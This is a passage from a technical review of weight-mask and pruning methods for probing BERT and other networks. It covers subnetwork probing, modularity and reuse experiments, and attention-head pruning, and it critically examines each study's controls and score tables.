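| 192 × 1 | 192 | 221,184 | 442,368 |
| 24 × 1 | 24 | 1,769,472 | 3,538,944 |
| 6 × 1 | 6 | 7,077,888 | 14,155,776 |
| 1 × 1 (weight) | 1 | 42,467,328 | 84,934,656 |

The two columns of counts differ because the paper gives the MLP matrices the same size as the attention ones, while Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert* and *Source code for transformers.configuration_bert* make them four times as large. Cutting the larger matrices into the stated blocks doubles every count. At the coarsest setting, the count is 72 only if one switch covers a whole matrix whatever its size, as Cao and colleagues describe it. The factor of two matters little here because the probes they compare differ in size by far more.

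Each block size divides the next larger one, so the best possible score on the training data can't fall as the blocks shrink, although the search may fail to reach that score.

The BERT code stores the weights on one input as a column, so a 768 × 1 "neuron" switch disconnects one input from one matrix. For example, a switch can disconnect the query matrix from a dimension of the residual stream that the key matrix still receives. A column corresponds to a hidden neuron in the usual sense only in the MLP's second matrix.

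Turning off a whole matrix is also different from removing a layer. If the mask turns off a layer's key matrix but leaves the biases, every token has the same key. All attention scores for a given query are then equal, and each head in that layer averages over the whole sentence, which the original heads may never have done. So even the coarsest mask can create new functions, though only a few are possible.

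### Complexity in bits

Cao and colleagues compare masks with MLP probes by counting the bits needed to send each probe to someone who already has BERT. A mask takes one bit per switch, so the number of switches limits how much information from the training data the mask can store.

The tagging dataset has 12,541 training sentences. A weight-level mask has roughly 6,800 switches per training sentence, in principle plenty to store the correct tags. A neuron-level mask has between four and nine per sentence, depending on which count is right, and a mask over 72 matrices has one for every 174 sentences.

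An MLP probe has real-valued parameters, so the number of bits needed to store it depends on their precision. A number between −1 and 1, stored to the nearest 0.001, takes about 11 bits. Cao and colleagues therefore plot a lower bound of 1 bit per parameter and an upper bound of 32. At full rank, r = 768, U and V have 1.18 million parameters, so even at 1 bit each the MLP probe needs at least ten times as many bits as a neuron-level mask.

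This measure leaves out the final classifier, which both probes have. For tagging, the classifier is a single linear layer from 768 dimensions to the dataset's 17 universal tags. It has about 13,000 trained weights, which hold far more than 72 bits. The bit count therefore measures only what the mask adds to the classifier, not the complexity of the whole trained system.

### Scores on trained and random models

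The three tasks were part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing and named entity recognition. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on and labels the relation. Its score is the share of words for which both the link and the label are correct. Named entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations. It is scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of names in the text that it finds.

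Cao and colleagues ran each probe on three models: pretrained BERT, BERT with its encoder layers reset to random weights but its word embeddings kept ("reset encoder"), and BERT with both encoder and embeddings reset ("reset all"). An ideal probe would do well on the pretrained model and badly on the others. All the masks in this comparison were neuron-level.

| Task and method | Pretrained | Reset encoder | Reset all |
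|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Tagging, MLP probe | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Tagging, fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Parsing, mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing, MLP probe | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Parsing, fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
| Named entities, mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Named entities, MLP probe | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
| Named entities, fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

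On the pretrained model, the mask scored higher than the MLP probe on every task, by ten points in parsing. According to the abstract, it was also less accurate on random models, but this is true of only three of the six comparisons. The mask scored lower on named entities with both random models and on parsing with the fully reset one. It scored higher on tagging with both random models, and slightly higher on parsing with the reset encoder. The only large difference among the six was 22 points, on named entities in the fully reset model.

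The gap between pretrained and random scores favors the mask more consistently. In parsing, the mask scored 32.6 points lower with a random encoder than with the pretrained one, compared with 22.6 points lower for the MLP probe. The mask's gap was also larger in the other five comparisons. Most of the difference between the two probes' gaps comes from the mask's higher scores on the pretrained model.

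Tagging scores were high with a random encoder because the embeddings were still trained. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a classifier can usually tag them correctly without any context. This makes tagging a poor test of whether the encoder layers had learned anything.

The random scores also partly reflect how well the training worked. Fine-tuning can change every weight, yet it scored lower on tagging with the reset encoder than either probe did. A method can score low on a random model because it couldn't build the function or because gradient descent didn't find it.

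### Stronger penalties

The appendix repeats the comparison with the sparsity penalty λ raised from 1 to 5, 25 and 125. For tagging, λ = 25 gives the result the abstract describes. The mask scored 90.66 on the pretrained model, just above the MLP probe, and 86.23 and 68.65 on the random models, just below it. For parsing, the mask's three-point advantage on the fully reset model, where a lower score is better, already reverses at λ = 5. There the mask scored 43.36 and the MLP probe 42.81.

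Cao and colleagues conclude that the mask separates trained from random models better than the MLP probe does at every penalty except 125. The one other exception is at λ = 25, where the gap between the pretrained model and the reset encoder on named entities was slightly smaller for the mask (14.4 points) than for the MLP probe (15.5).

At λ = 125, the pretrained model scored lower than the model with the reset encoder on two tasks, with 84.86 against 86.10 on tagging and 50.67 against 57.56 on named entities. The two models have the same embeddings, so switching off every encoder weight would leave nearly the same network, apart from biases and LayerNorm settings. A good enough search should therefore have brought the pretrained model close to the reset one. A trained mask's score is best read as a lower bound on what the best mask could achieve.

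### What 72 switches can do

Cao and colleagues varied the block size only on the pretrained model. For tagging and parsing, the mask reached high accuracy with 72 bits, one per matrix. The MLP probe's accuracy dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits, which corresponds to a rank of about 13 at 1 bit per parameter. A rank-1 MLP probe has 1,536 parameters, so the comparison includes no MLP probe near 72 bits.

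This is the best evidence in the paper that pretrained BERT already contains what the tasks require. Seventy-two switches can't store the tags of 12,541 sentences or adjust individual weights to build a parser. The distinctions the final classifier relies on must therefore come almost entirely from the pretrained weights, though the classifier still has to learn which distinctions matter.

The contribution of the 72 switches is harder to judge because neither of the paper's tables gives a score for the classifier without a mask. If the classifier alone parsed nearly as well, we would learn little from the mask. Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, report that training only the last layer on top of BERT failed on a set of sentence-level tasks. Their tasks and classifiers were different, so this result can't replace the missing baseline.

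### Where the surviving weights lie

A mask can also suggest which parts of a model perform a task. Cao and colleagues pruned as much as they could while keeping accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning, then counted what remained in the attention heads of each layer. The scores in their appendix suggest that they used λ = 25 for tagging and parsing and λ = 5 for named entities.

In the pretrained model, the surviving weights for tagging were in the lowest layers, those for parsing were higher, and those for named entities were higher still. Tenney and colleagues had found the same order in 2019 by training classifiers on BERT's layers. The residual stream could explain this order. Once an early layer has added a word's part of speech to the stream, that information can reach the classifier even if the mask removes nearly all the weights in later layers. A task that depends on information computed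 in later layers needs more of the weights there.

In the reset encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers, which is evidence that the pruning method does not itself favour certain layers whatever the model contains. The evidence is weaker for parsing and named entities, because none of the four penalties brought the reset encoder within 10% of fine-tuning that same model on those tasks. The even spread there comes from masks that never worked well.

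The number of surviving weights in a layer also depends on the search, because a penalty that is too weak may leave in weights that the task doesn't need. A layer with few surviving weights may still be essential. To show that the task depends on a layer, one would have to remove the layer's surviving weights and measure how much performance drops.

### The missing control at weight level

The random-model scores in both of the paper's tables come from neuron-level masks, and the appendix changes only the penalty, so there is no score for a weight-level mask on a random BERT. The control therefore supports the method at only one of nine block sizes, and a weight-level mask has 768 times as many switches. Weight-level masks can build functions that no neuron in the original model computes, so the neuron-level control doesn't justify treating a good weight-level score on pretrained BERT as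 evidence of an existing mechanism.

Researchers have often drawn that inference anyway. *A Win-win Deal* (2022) trains weight-level masks on frozen BERT and finds that, below 50% sparsity, the masked model performs comparably to a fully fine-tuned one. The paper concludes that subnetworks for the tasks "already exist" in pretrained BERT. This result does not establish whether BERT was using those weights together in that way.

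Radiya-Dixit and Wang had already run something close to the missing control. They trained weight-level masks on BERT for MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the masked model reached an F1 of 91.3, compared with 89.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. When they shuffled the pretrained weights first, the masked model reached only 81.2. Answering "yes" to every pair gives the same score, since about 68% of the evaluation pairs are paraphrases, so training a mask on shuffled weights seems to have produced nothing useful.

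The shuffled-BERT result is evidence that the arrangement of the pretrained weights matters, but the search was short. Training on MRPC took 345 steps, whereas Cao and colleagues went through their data 30 times. The translation masks in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) are trained on random weights, and the image experiments described earlier also got good accuracy from random weights. The result shows that weight-level masks don't build functions automatically, but it leaves open what a longer search would find.

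Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, got the opposite result on narrower tasks. They trained weight-level masks on a small version of BERT to isolate a single grammatical feature, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. When they repeated this on randomly initialised copies as a control, the masks again produced subnetworks that did better on the target feature than on the other feature in the task. On this test alone, a random model could appear to contain a dedicated part for the subject's number.

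Removing the subnetwork gave clearer results. If a model uses a subnetwork for one feature, removing it should hurt that feature more than the other. In the random models, however, the remaining network often did better on the target feature than on the other. For the small BERT, the results after removal differed significantly between trained and random models in all four comparisons. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the random subnetworks played no causal role in the models' behaviour.

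### Later tests of the method

Coarser masks can also fail the random-model control. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues (2023) adapted subnetwork probing to mask whole components, such as a head's query, key or value vectors. They dropped the trained classifier and trained the mask so that the masked model's output probabilities matched the full model's. They tried replacing the masked components' outputs with zeros and with their outputs on corrupted inputs.

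As a control, Conmy and colleagues scrambled a two-layer, attention-only model by permuting its query, key and value matrices. They trained masks to make the scrambled model imitate the original on induction, the task of continuing a sequence like A B … A with B. All the methods they tested came much closer to the original when the model was intact. But subnetwork probing with zeros also brought the scrambled model closer to the original, and the version with corrupted inputs did so to some extent. They take this as a sign that the method is somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

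A random model is also an imperfect control, because a mask that can do nothing with random weights might still build a new function from pretrained features. The control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, addresses this more directly. It gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the probe on the pretrained model. BERT cannot have learned these labels in advance, so any success comes from the probe. Cao and colleagues mention control tasks but don't report using them. Running them at all nine block sizes would show at which size the mask starts to learn tasks itself, though the experiment would still have to separate the mask's contribution from the final classifier's.

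*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) changes the method by training a mask inside a single attention or MLP block, to find the weights that compute a particular intermediate quantity. It tests the resulting circuit first with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each output vector the label of the closest known example and so has no weights to train, and then by removing the circuit from the model. The removal test matters because the mask itself is still trained on labelled data. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses the original form of the method, with the hard concrete formula, the sparsity penalty and one mask switch per weight.

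## Using weight masks to test whether networks reuse their parts

A programmer who needs to add two pairs of numbers writes one addition routine and calls it twice. A neural network could learn one set of weights for addition and use it for both pairs, or it could learn a separate set for each pair. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used weight-level masks to find out which happens.

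They call a set of weights that performs a particular function a module, and they look for two properties. Specialisation means the network uses different weights for very different functions. Reuse means it uses the same weights each time it performs the same function. Both are matters of degree, and a network can have one without the other.

The researchers train a network on several functions together, freeze its weights, and then train one mask per function, using only examples of that function. Each weight starts with a 90% chance of being on. Mask values are strictly on or off even during training, because a fractional value would rescale a weight and could change what the network computes. To set the sparsity penalty, the researchers train a mask on the full task, raise the penalty until accuracy starts to fall, and then lower it slightly.

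Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two masks overlap. It is the number of weights both keep divided by the number at least one keeps. IoU depends on the sizes of the masks. If one keeps 100 weights and the other 380, it can't exceed about 0.26, even if the larger mask contains the smaller one. Csordás and colleagues therefore rely mostly on accuracy. They test each function's mask on the other function, and they also invert each mask, removing that function's weights and keeping the rest.

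### Why single weights

Take a network with four inputs, one hidden neuron h and two outputs, u and v:

h = relu(a + b + c − d), u = h, v = h

Suppose the inputs are positive and arrive one pair at a time, with the other pair at zero. The network then computes u = a + b from the first pair and, when c is larger than d, v = c − d from the second.

A weight-level mask for addition keeps the weights from a and b to neuron h and the weight from h to u. The mask for subtraction keeps the weights from c and d to h and the weight from h to v. The two masks share no weights, and removing the weights in one leaves the other function intact. A neuron-level mask, which has a single switch for h, would keep h for both functions, so the overlap would be complete, and removing h would destroy both. Someone who saw only the neuron-level result would conclude that the network uses the same part to add and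 subtract.

Csordás and colleagues compare neurons to wires. The weights do the computing, and several computations can send their results along the same wire.

### Addition learned twice

Their first experiment tests specialisation. The network receives two two-digit numbers and an instruction to add or multiply them, modulo 100. Both operations use the same inputs and outputs, which encourages the network to share weights between them.

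The second experiment tests reuse by having a network compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The function is the same for both pairs, so the hidden layers could handle them with the same weights. Csordás and colleagues fed the feedforward network one pair at a time, since shared weights couldn't process both at once. They also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a state from step to step.

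All the networks learned their tasks almost perfectly. The table gives accuracy, in percent, after removing the weights in one function's mask:

| Network | Weights removed | Same function | Other function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | addition | 13 | 69 (multiplication) |
| Feedforward | multiplication | 17 | 20 (addition) |
| LSTM | addition | 2 | 6 (multiplication) |
| LSTM | multiplication | 2 | 1 (addition) |
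| Feedforward | a + b | 20 | 94 (c + d) |
| Feedforward | c + d | 21 | 92 (a + b) |
| LSTM | a + b | 2 | 100 (c + d) |
| LSTM | c + d | 2 | 99 (a + b) |

The two additions turned out to be more separate than addition and multiplication. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where a function's inputs and outputs are than on what the function does. In the first experiment, the masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between, which they take as some tendency to specialise. The removal results support this only for the feedforward network, and only in one direction. (Multiplication also used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so removing it did more damage.)

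Applied alone, each mask gave 100% accuracy on its own function and at most 3% on the other. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the two functions use separate weights, because a mask trained only on addition can remove the weights that process the instruction to multiply. Indeed, the masked feedforward network kept adding when the input specified multiplication.

A small transformer in the *NeuroSurgeon* paper by Lepori and colleagues showed a pattern similar to the first experiment's. Its masks for addition and multiplication overlapped almost entirely in the first layer's MLP but very little in the second layer's.

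### Why reuse may be hard to learn

To add c and d with the same adder it uses for a and b, a network has to convert c and d into the form the adder takes, and then send the result to a different output. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this routing is the difficult part. In an ordinary network the same weights must both move data and transform it, and nothing in training favors separating the two.

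Attention only partly helps a transformer reuse its parts. The model applies the same weights at every token position, so it could compute both products in a·b + c·d with one multiplier. In a·b·c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it must happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

Another experiment made the routing easier. It used MNIST digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. A new first layer can undo the shuffling, so the later layers could be reused unchanged. Csordás and colleagues reset the first layer for each task, froze the later weights that earlier tasks had used, and trained the masks and free weights together. While free capacity remained, tasks shared less than 20% of the weights, although full sharing was possible. Sharing in the later layers rose considerably when the masks were initialized so that old weights were likely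 to be on and free weights were likely to be off.

Networks that were too small for their task shared more weights, and the shuffled-digit network began to share when it ran out of free weights. The feedforward networks in the arithmetic experiments had five layers of 2,000 units, but a network with layers of 400, 400 and 200 units could learn to add and multiply. The failure to reuse parts was therefore found in networks with room to learn the same thing twice.

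### New combinations

Without reuse, each copy of a function learns from only part of the data. If a network multiplies a by b with one set of weights and (c + d) by e with another, training on the larger numbers in the second case does not improve the weights used in the first. This could help explain why networks often fail on new combinations of operations they have already learned.

SCAN, a dataset of simple commands, tests for this failure. The command "jump twice" should produce "JUMP JUMP". In one version, the training commands contain "jump" only by itself, and the test commands combine it with other words. A network that fails might have learned a general rule for "twice" but not how to apply it to "jump", or it might have learned only patterns for particular combinations.

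Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks reuse a general rule by training an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands, including combinations such as "jump twice". They then trained masks on a restricted set that left out those combinations but kept other verbs with "twice". If the networks applied a general rule for "twice", the masks should keep it, and "jump twice" should still work. Instead, accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half the output-layer weights for "JUMP".

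They conclude that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations. The result is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. Because "jump" appears only on its own in the restricted set, a mask trained to keep few weights can keep a shortcut for that one command and remove the connections that feed "jump" into a general rule. The masked networks also did better on the combinations than networks trained on the restricted set from the start, so they had retained something useful for handling combinations.

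Transformers trained on school mathematics gave a similar result. On five kinds of problem, including sorting and differentiation, masks trained on easy examples lowered accuracy on hard ones. Csordás and colleagues note that the size of the drop is hard to interpret because the hard set also contains some easy problems.

### Removing one class of images

Image classifiers are thought to rely heavily on features that many classes share. To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then trained one mask on all the classes and ten more that each left out a different class. They always used the all-class mask for the output layer, so that the left-out class kept its connections there.

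Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 points in a simple convolutional network, and by close to 100 points for some classes in ResNet-110, a much deeper network. Accuracy on the other classes fell little. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the simple network classified many airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

These masks show that a class can depend on weights the other classes don't need. This dependence may be weaker than the masks suggest, because training a mask without airplane images rewards removing any weight that wrongly raises the airplane score.

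### Structural compositionality

Lepori and colleagues looked for specialisation within a single compound task. In their image version, a network sees four pictures, each containing two shapes, and has to find the odd one out. In the other three, one shape is inside the other and touching it. The network could learn "inside" and "touching" separately and combine them, or it could learn only the combination. They call the first possibility structural compositionality.

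The test is the same as for the grammatical features in BERT. If a network is structurally compositional, the subnetwork selected by a mask trained for "inside" should do better on "inside" than on "touching", and the network with that subnetwork removed should do better on "touching".

The results mostly went in this direction, but for ResNet-50 the removal results differed significantly from those of random networks in only three of six comparisons. In networks trained on whether shapes touch and how many there are, only "touching" passed the test. Lepori and colleagues describe "touching" as a small, modular subnetwork and "number" as more diffuse, but in two of the three networks, the masks for "touching" kept at least eight times as many weights as those for "number".

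The choice of settings also favoured finding modules. For each network and rule, Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 settings of the mask search and kept the one that gave the largest difference on validation data after removal. They then used the settings chosen for the trained networks on the random ones.

Lepori and colleagues say that their findings extend those of Csordás and colleagues, who never searched for a subnetwork behind a general operation such as "repeat" in SCAN. The findings are compatible, since structural compositionality requires only that the parts be separable, not that the network use the same part in two places.

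*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* does report reuse, in a small transformer trained on two arithmetic tasks. Both tasks need *a* modulo 29, but only the first needs *b* modulo 31 and only the second needs *c* modulo 23. Removing the neurons for the shared quantity reduced accuracy to about 4% on both tasks. Removing those for *b* reduced it to 3% on the first task and 28% on the second, and removing those for *c* reduced it to 48% on the first and 5% on the second. Both tasks read *a* from the same input, so this result is consistent with the idea that sharing depends on inputs and outputs. However, the masks were neuron-level, so they could have missed separate connections into the same neurons.

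In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained neuron-level masks for ten string operations in a 58-million-parameter transformer. Masks for related operations overlapped noticeably, and some worked on each other's tasks. For example, the masks for echoing a string's last symbol and for repeating the whole string also worked for copying. A mask's success on another task is better evidence of a common mechanism than overlap is, though a mask for repeating may work for copying because repeating includes copying.

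### A better subnetwork inside a transformer

If a network contains both general rules and narrower patterns, a mask might remove the narrower patterns and leave a subnetwork that generalises better than the full network. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* tests this with subnetwork probing. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modify only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, such phrases modify indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat", or subjects.

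| Task and new position | Full model | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Semantic parsing, indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Translation, subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Semantic parsing, subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

According to the study, the high scores suggest that part of the model already had a solution. But the masks were trained on sentences with the new structures and kept roughly 50% to 70% of the weights. Masks in that range also work well on image networks with random weights, and the study had no random-model control. However, the same search reached only 12.4% in the last row, so training a mask didn't automatically supply a missing ability.

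The study also erased grammatical information from the model's internal vectors. Erasing all information about phrase boundaries reduced the indirect-object subnetworks' performance to nearly zero. Erasing only the boundaries of phrases attached to indirect objects reduced it much less, although a solution based on grammatical rules should need those boundaries. The subnetworks therefore seem to combine grammar with some shortcut.

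A newer study supports the idea that routing is the obstacle. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained a network on five tasks, including a + b, ab and a(a + b). A penalty on weight size during training made the weights in the deeper layers more specific to single tasks. They then extracted the weights for addition and the weights for multiplication, used the first set to compute a + b, and passed the result and a to the second. With the stronger penalties, this matched or beat the full network's accuracy on a(a + b) without retraining. The experiment shows that the parts can be reused, but because the researchers did the routing themselves, it doesn't show that the network reuses them.

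### Different masks or different mechanisms

Low overlap between two masks may not mean that the network has two mechanisms. If the network can compute a function in several equally good ways, two searches can find different ones by chance.

One check is to train several masks for the same function and measure their overlap as intersection over union (IoU). Csordás and colleagues did this on image networks, using pairs of CIFAR-10 classes as tasks, and found a mean IoU of 0.93. Lepori and colleagues did it on one ResNet-50. Three masks for the rule "inside" had an IoU of at least 0.96 in every layer, but for three "number" masks it ranged from 0.13 to 0.52. Between the two rules, IoU was only 0.03 to 0.12 in the convolutional layers. Random masks of the same sizes would have an IoU of about 0.1, so the two rules shared few weights, but not clearly fewer than chance would produce.

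Another check is to build sharing into a network and test whether the masks reveal it. In the double-addition network, Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, making the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers, so the low overlap in the original network was not just noise in the search.

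Csordás and colleagues also tested whether hidden weights could replace each other. They removed the weights for a + b from the hidden layers only, and used the full-task mask for the input and output layers. The feedforward network scored 7% on a + b and 62% on c + d, which suggests separate mechanisms. But when they left the input and output layers unmasked, accuracy was around 90% on both pairs. The network apparently had several ways to add, and each mask had kept only one of them. They do not explain this, but if anything it strengthens the case against reuse.

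*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks small enough to list every candidate circuit, and finds that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes "phantom specialization", in which circuits extracted from different inputs have different connections but work on each other's inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that the differing circuits it found were not interchangeable. Low overlap between circuits therefore may or may not reflect separate mechanisms, and each case has to be tested by swapping the masks.

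## Pruning fine-tuned BERT by heads and by weights

Attention heads are convenient to switch off because each has its own attention pattern that a researcher can inspect. In 2019, two groups found that they could remove many heads from trained transformers with little loss in performance.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested an English-to-French translation model and a BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The translation model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 96 heads. When heads were removed one at a time, only eight of them made a significant difference, and for four of those eight, removal improved the translations. When heads were removed from all layers together, the translation model could lose only about 20% of its heads and BERT about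 40% before performance dropped noticeably. A head that seems dispensable on its own may have a substitute elsewhere, so that performance suffers when both are removed.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) went further in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model. They gave each head a hard concrete switch to select which to remove. The pruning lowered the model's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, by 0.15 from just under 30. Before pruning, they had found that some heads nearly always attended to the previous or next word, some linked words in a grammatical relation such as verb and object, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. Heads with these roles were the last to be pruned, and Voita and colleagues concluded that the model relies mainly on a few specialised heads.

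However, the encoder was still being trained while its heads were pruned. As the number of heads fell, some roles moved to other heads, and heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The last heads left were therefore partly doing what other heads had done in the original model.

### Scoring a head

Michel and colleagues decided which heads to remove with a score that later work on BERT adopted. Suppose we multiply the output of head h by a switch ξ_h, which is 1 in the full model. The score is the average size of the slope of the loss L with respect to that switch:

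I_h = E|∂L/∂ξ_h| = E|Att_h(x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂Att_h(x)|

Here Att_h(x) is the head's output on example x, and E is the average over examples. The second form follows from the chain rule. It is large when the head's output is large and points in a direction that affects the loss.

Turning a head off moves its switch from 1 to 0, so the slope of the loss at 1 predicts the change in loss well only if the loss is roughly linear between 1 and 0. Taking the absolute value of each example's slope stops examples where the head helps from cancelling those where it hurts, but it also gives a harmful head as high a score as a useful one. If two heads can replace each other, both may score low.

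### One model, two kinds of mask

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) pruned the same fine-tuned models at two granularities. They fine-tuned BERT-base on the nine tasks of GLUE, a standard set of English tests, with five random seeds per task. The seed set the starting weights of the classifier on top of BERT.

The coarse masks came from scoring heads and whole MLPs with the score from Michel and colleagues, then removing the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and one MLP each round. The weight-level masks came from removing the 10% of weights with the smallest magnitude each round, excluding the embeddings. In both cases, pruning continued for as long as the model kept 90% of its original performance.

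The parts that remained after pruning formed the "good" subnetwork. Prasanna and colleagues compared it with a random subnetwork of the same size and with a "bad" one built from the pruned parts. Most good subnetworks contained more than half of the model, so there were too few pruned parts to build a bad subnetwork of equal size. The researchers filled the gap with parts chosen at random from the good subnetwork.

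They tested each subnetwork right after pruning, then retrained it by resetting the remaining weights to their pretrained values and fine-tuning, and tested it again. The table gives the mean scores before and after retraining on five of the tasks. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in STS-B it rates how similar two sentences are. The CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

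| Subnetwork | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, good | 76 → 80 | 83 → 89 | 84 → 87 | 51 → 50 | 80 → 75 |
| Heads and MLPs, random | 64 → 79 | 69 → 84 | 69 → 89 | 43 → 42 | 53 → 79 |
| Heads and MLPs, bad | 60 → 80 | 63 → 77 | 62 → 86 | 34 → 41 | 32 → 61 |
| Weights, good | 78 → 84 | 84 → 91 | 85 → 92 | 52 → 54 | 82 → 88 |
| Weights, random | 33 → 76 | 51 → 81 | 55 → 83 | 2 → 16 | 8 → 24 |
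| Weights, bad | 32 → 62 | 51 → 61 | 49 → 82 | 0 → 2 | 5 → 8 |
| Full model | 84 | 92 | 93 | 56 | 89 |
| Always the most common answer | 35 | 51 | 51 | 0 | 2 |

(The paper's main text gives 24 instead of 2 for the retrained bad weights on CoLA, but the average printed beside it only fits 2.)

Which parts the mask kept hardly mattered when pruning heads and MLPs. Averaged over all nine tasks, the retrained subnetworks scored about 73 (good), 71 (random) and 67 (bad). The bad ones did about as well as older recurrent networks built on pretrained word vectors, which scored 66 to 68. The choice mattered much more when pruning single weights, with averages of about 76 (good), 60 (random) and 51 (bad). Prasanna and colleagues also trained a BERT that started from random weights and was randomly pruned to the size of the bad head-level subnetwork. It averaged 52, so the bad weight-level subnetworks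 learned no better than a BERT that had never been pretrained.

Two differences between the masks make this comparison uneven. First, the weight-level masks removed 10–15% more of the model on seven of the nine tasks, so their bad subnetworks needed fewer parts from the good ones to match them in size. If a good subnetwork keeps 65% of the model, the bad one must take nearly half of its parts from it, whereas at 50% it can take none. Second, the bad weight-level subnetworks consist mostly of the smallest weights in the model, while the bad head-level ones contain complete heads with weights of ordinary size. The bad weight-level subnetworks may train badly because they start with weak signals, regardless of what their weights encode.

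To avoid the overlap, Prasanna and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they kept only the heads and MLPs that had survived under all five seeds. For most tasks, this left 10–26% of the weights. They compared these "super-survivors" with an equally small set of the heads and MLPs least likely to survive. After retraining, the super-survivors scored about the same as the other set on MNLI (76 against 77) and SST-2 (84 against 83), but much better on QNLI (83 against 57), CoLA (49 against 13) and STS-B (80 against 13).

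According to the paper, the bad subnetworks did nearly as well on six of the nine tasks. But on three of those six, neither set of subnetworks scored more than a few points above what always giving the most common answer would score, so their similar results there are weak evidence. The support for the finding comes mainly from the other three tasks, MNLI, SST-2 and QQP, the last of which involves spotting duplicate questions.

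### Performing a task and learning it

The experiment combines the question of whether a part of the fine-tuned model already performs the task with the question of whether that part could learn it with training. The answers can differ. Before retraining, the super-survivors scored 34 on MNLI and the least likely survivors scored 32, both no better than guessing. After retraining, both had learned the task about equally well.

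Retraining can only show what a part of the model can learn. It started from pretrained weights and a fresh classifier, so only the embeddings and the choice of mask were kept from fine-tuning. The score of 77 shows that those heads and MLPs are a good starting point for learning MNLI. It doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model had been using them, because the score would be the same either way. Retraining is the right test for the original lottery ticket hypothesis, which is about what a subnetwork can learn, but it can't locate a mechanism in a model that already does the task.

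The scores before retraining are better evidence of what the model currently uses, but they also need careful interpretation. The good subnetworks reach 90% of the full model's score by construction, and Prasanna and colleagues selected and tested them on the same examples. The random weight-level subnetworks scored near chance, but deleting about half the weights at random damages practically every neuron, so this doesn't show that the missing weights were the ones that mattered for the task. The bad head-level subnetworks still scored 60 on MNLI. The model may have had redundant ways to reach the answer, or the surviving components added to match the good subnetworks' size may have been enough.

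### Which heads survived

The heads that survived pruning varied from seed to seed. Prasanna and colleagues measured the agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found values from 0.15 to 0.32 across the nine tasks. If the good subnetworks held the knowledge a task needs, one would expect much the same heads to survive under every seed. The surviving heads may have varied because most heads had similarly low importance scores in any round, so the procedure could have removed almost any of them with about the same result.

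However, each seed also produced a different fine-tuned model. The masks may have differed because the models worked differently, or because each model could perform about as well with many different sets of heads removed. The kappa values cannot distinguish between these explanations.

To study the attention patterns of the super-survivors, Prasanna and colleagues trained a small image classifier to sort attention maps into types, such as attention to the next or previous word, attention to punctuation and special tokens, and a "heterogeneous" type for everything irregular. Only the heterogeneous maps could reflect complex grammatical relations, so their share gives a rough upper limit on how many heads track them. The correlation between being a super-survivor and having a heterogeneous pattern was 0.015, or 0.025 after accounting for the size of the vectors each head moves.

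This finding contradicts Voita and colleagues less than it seems to. Many important heads in BERT attended to neighbouring words, which Voita and colleagues counted as a specialised role but Prasanna and colleagues did not count as linguistic knowledge.

Attention patterns are also weak evidence of what a head contributes. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that match brackets. They proved that the attention in one layer can be nearly random while the network still predicts correctly. The networks they trained reached at least 97% accuracy with very different attention patterns.

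### Better ways to choose heads

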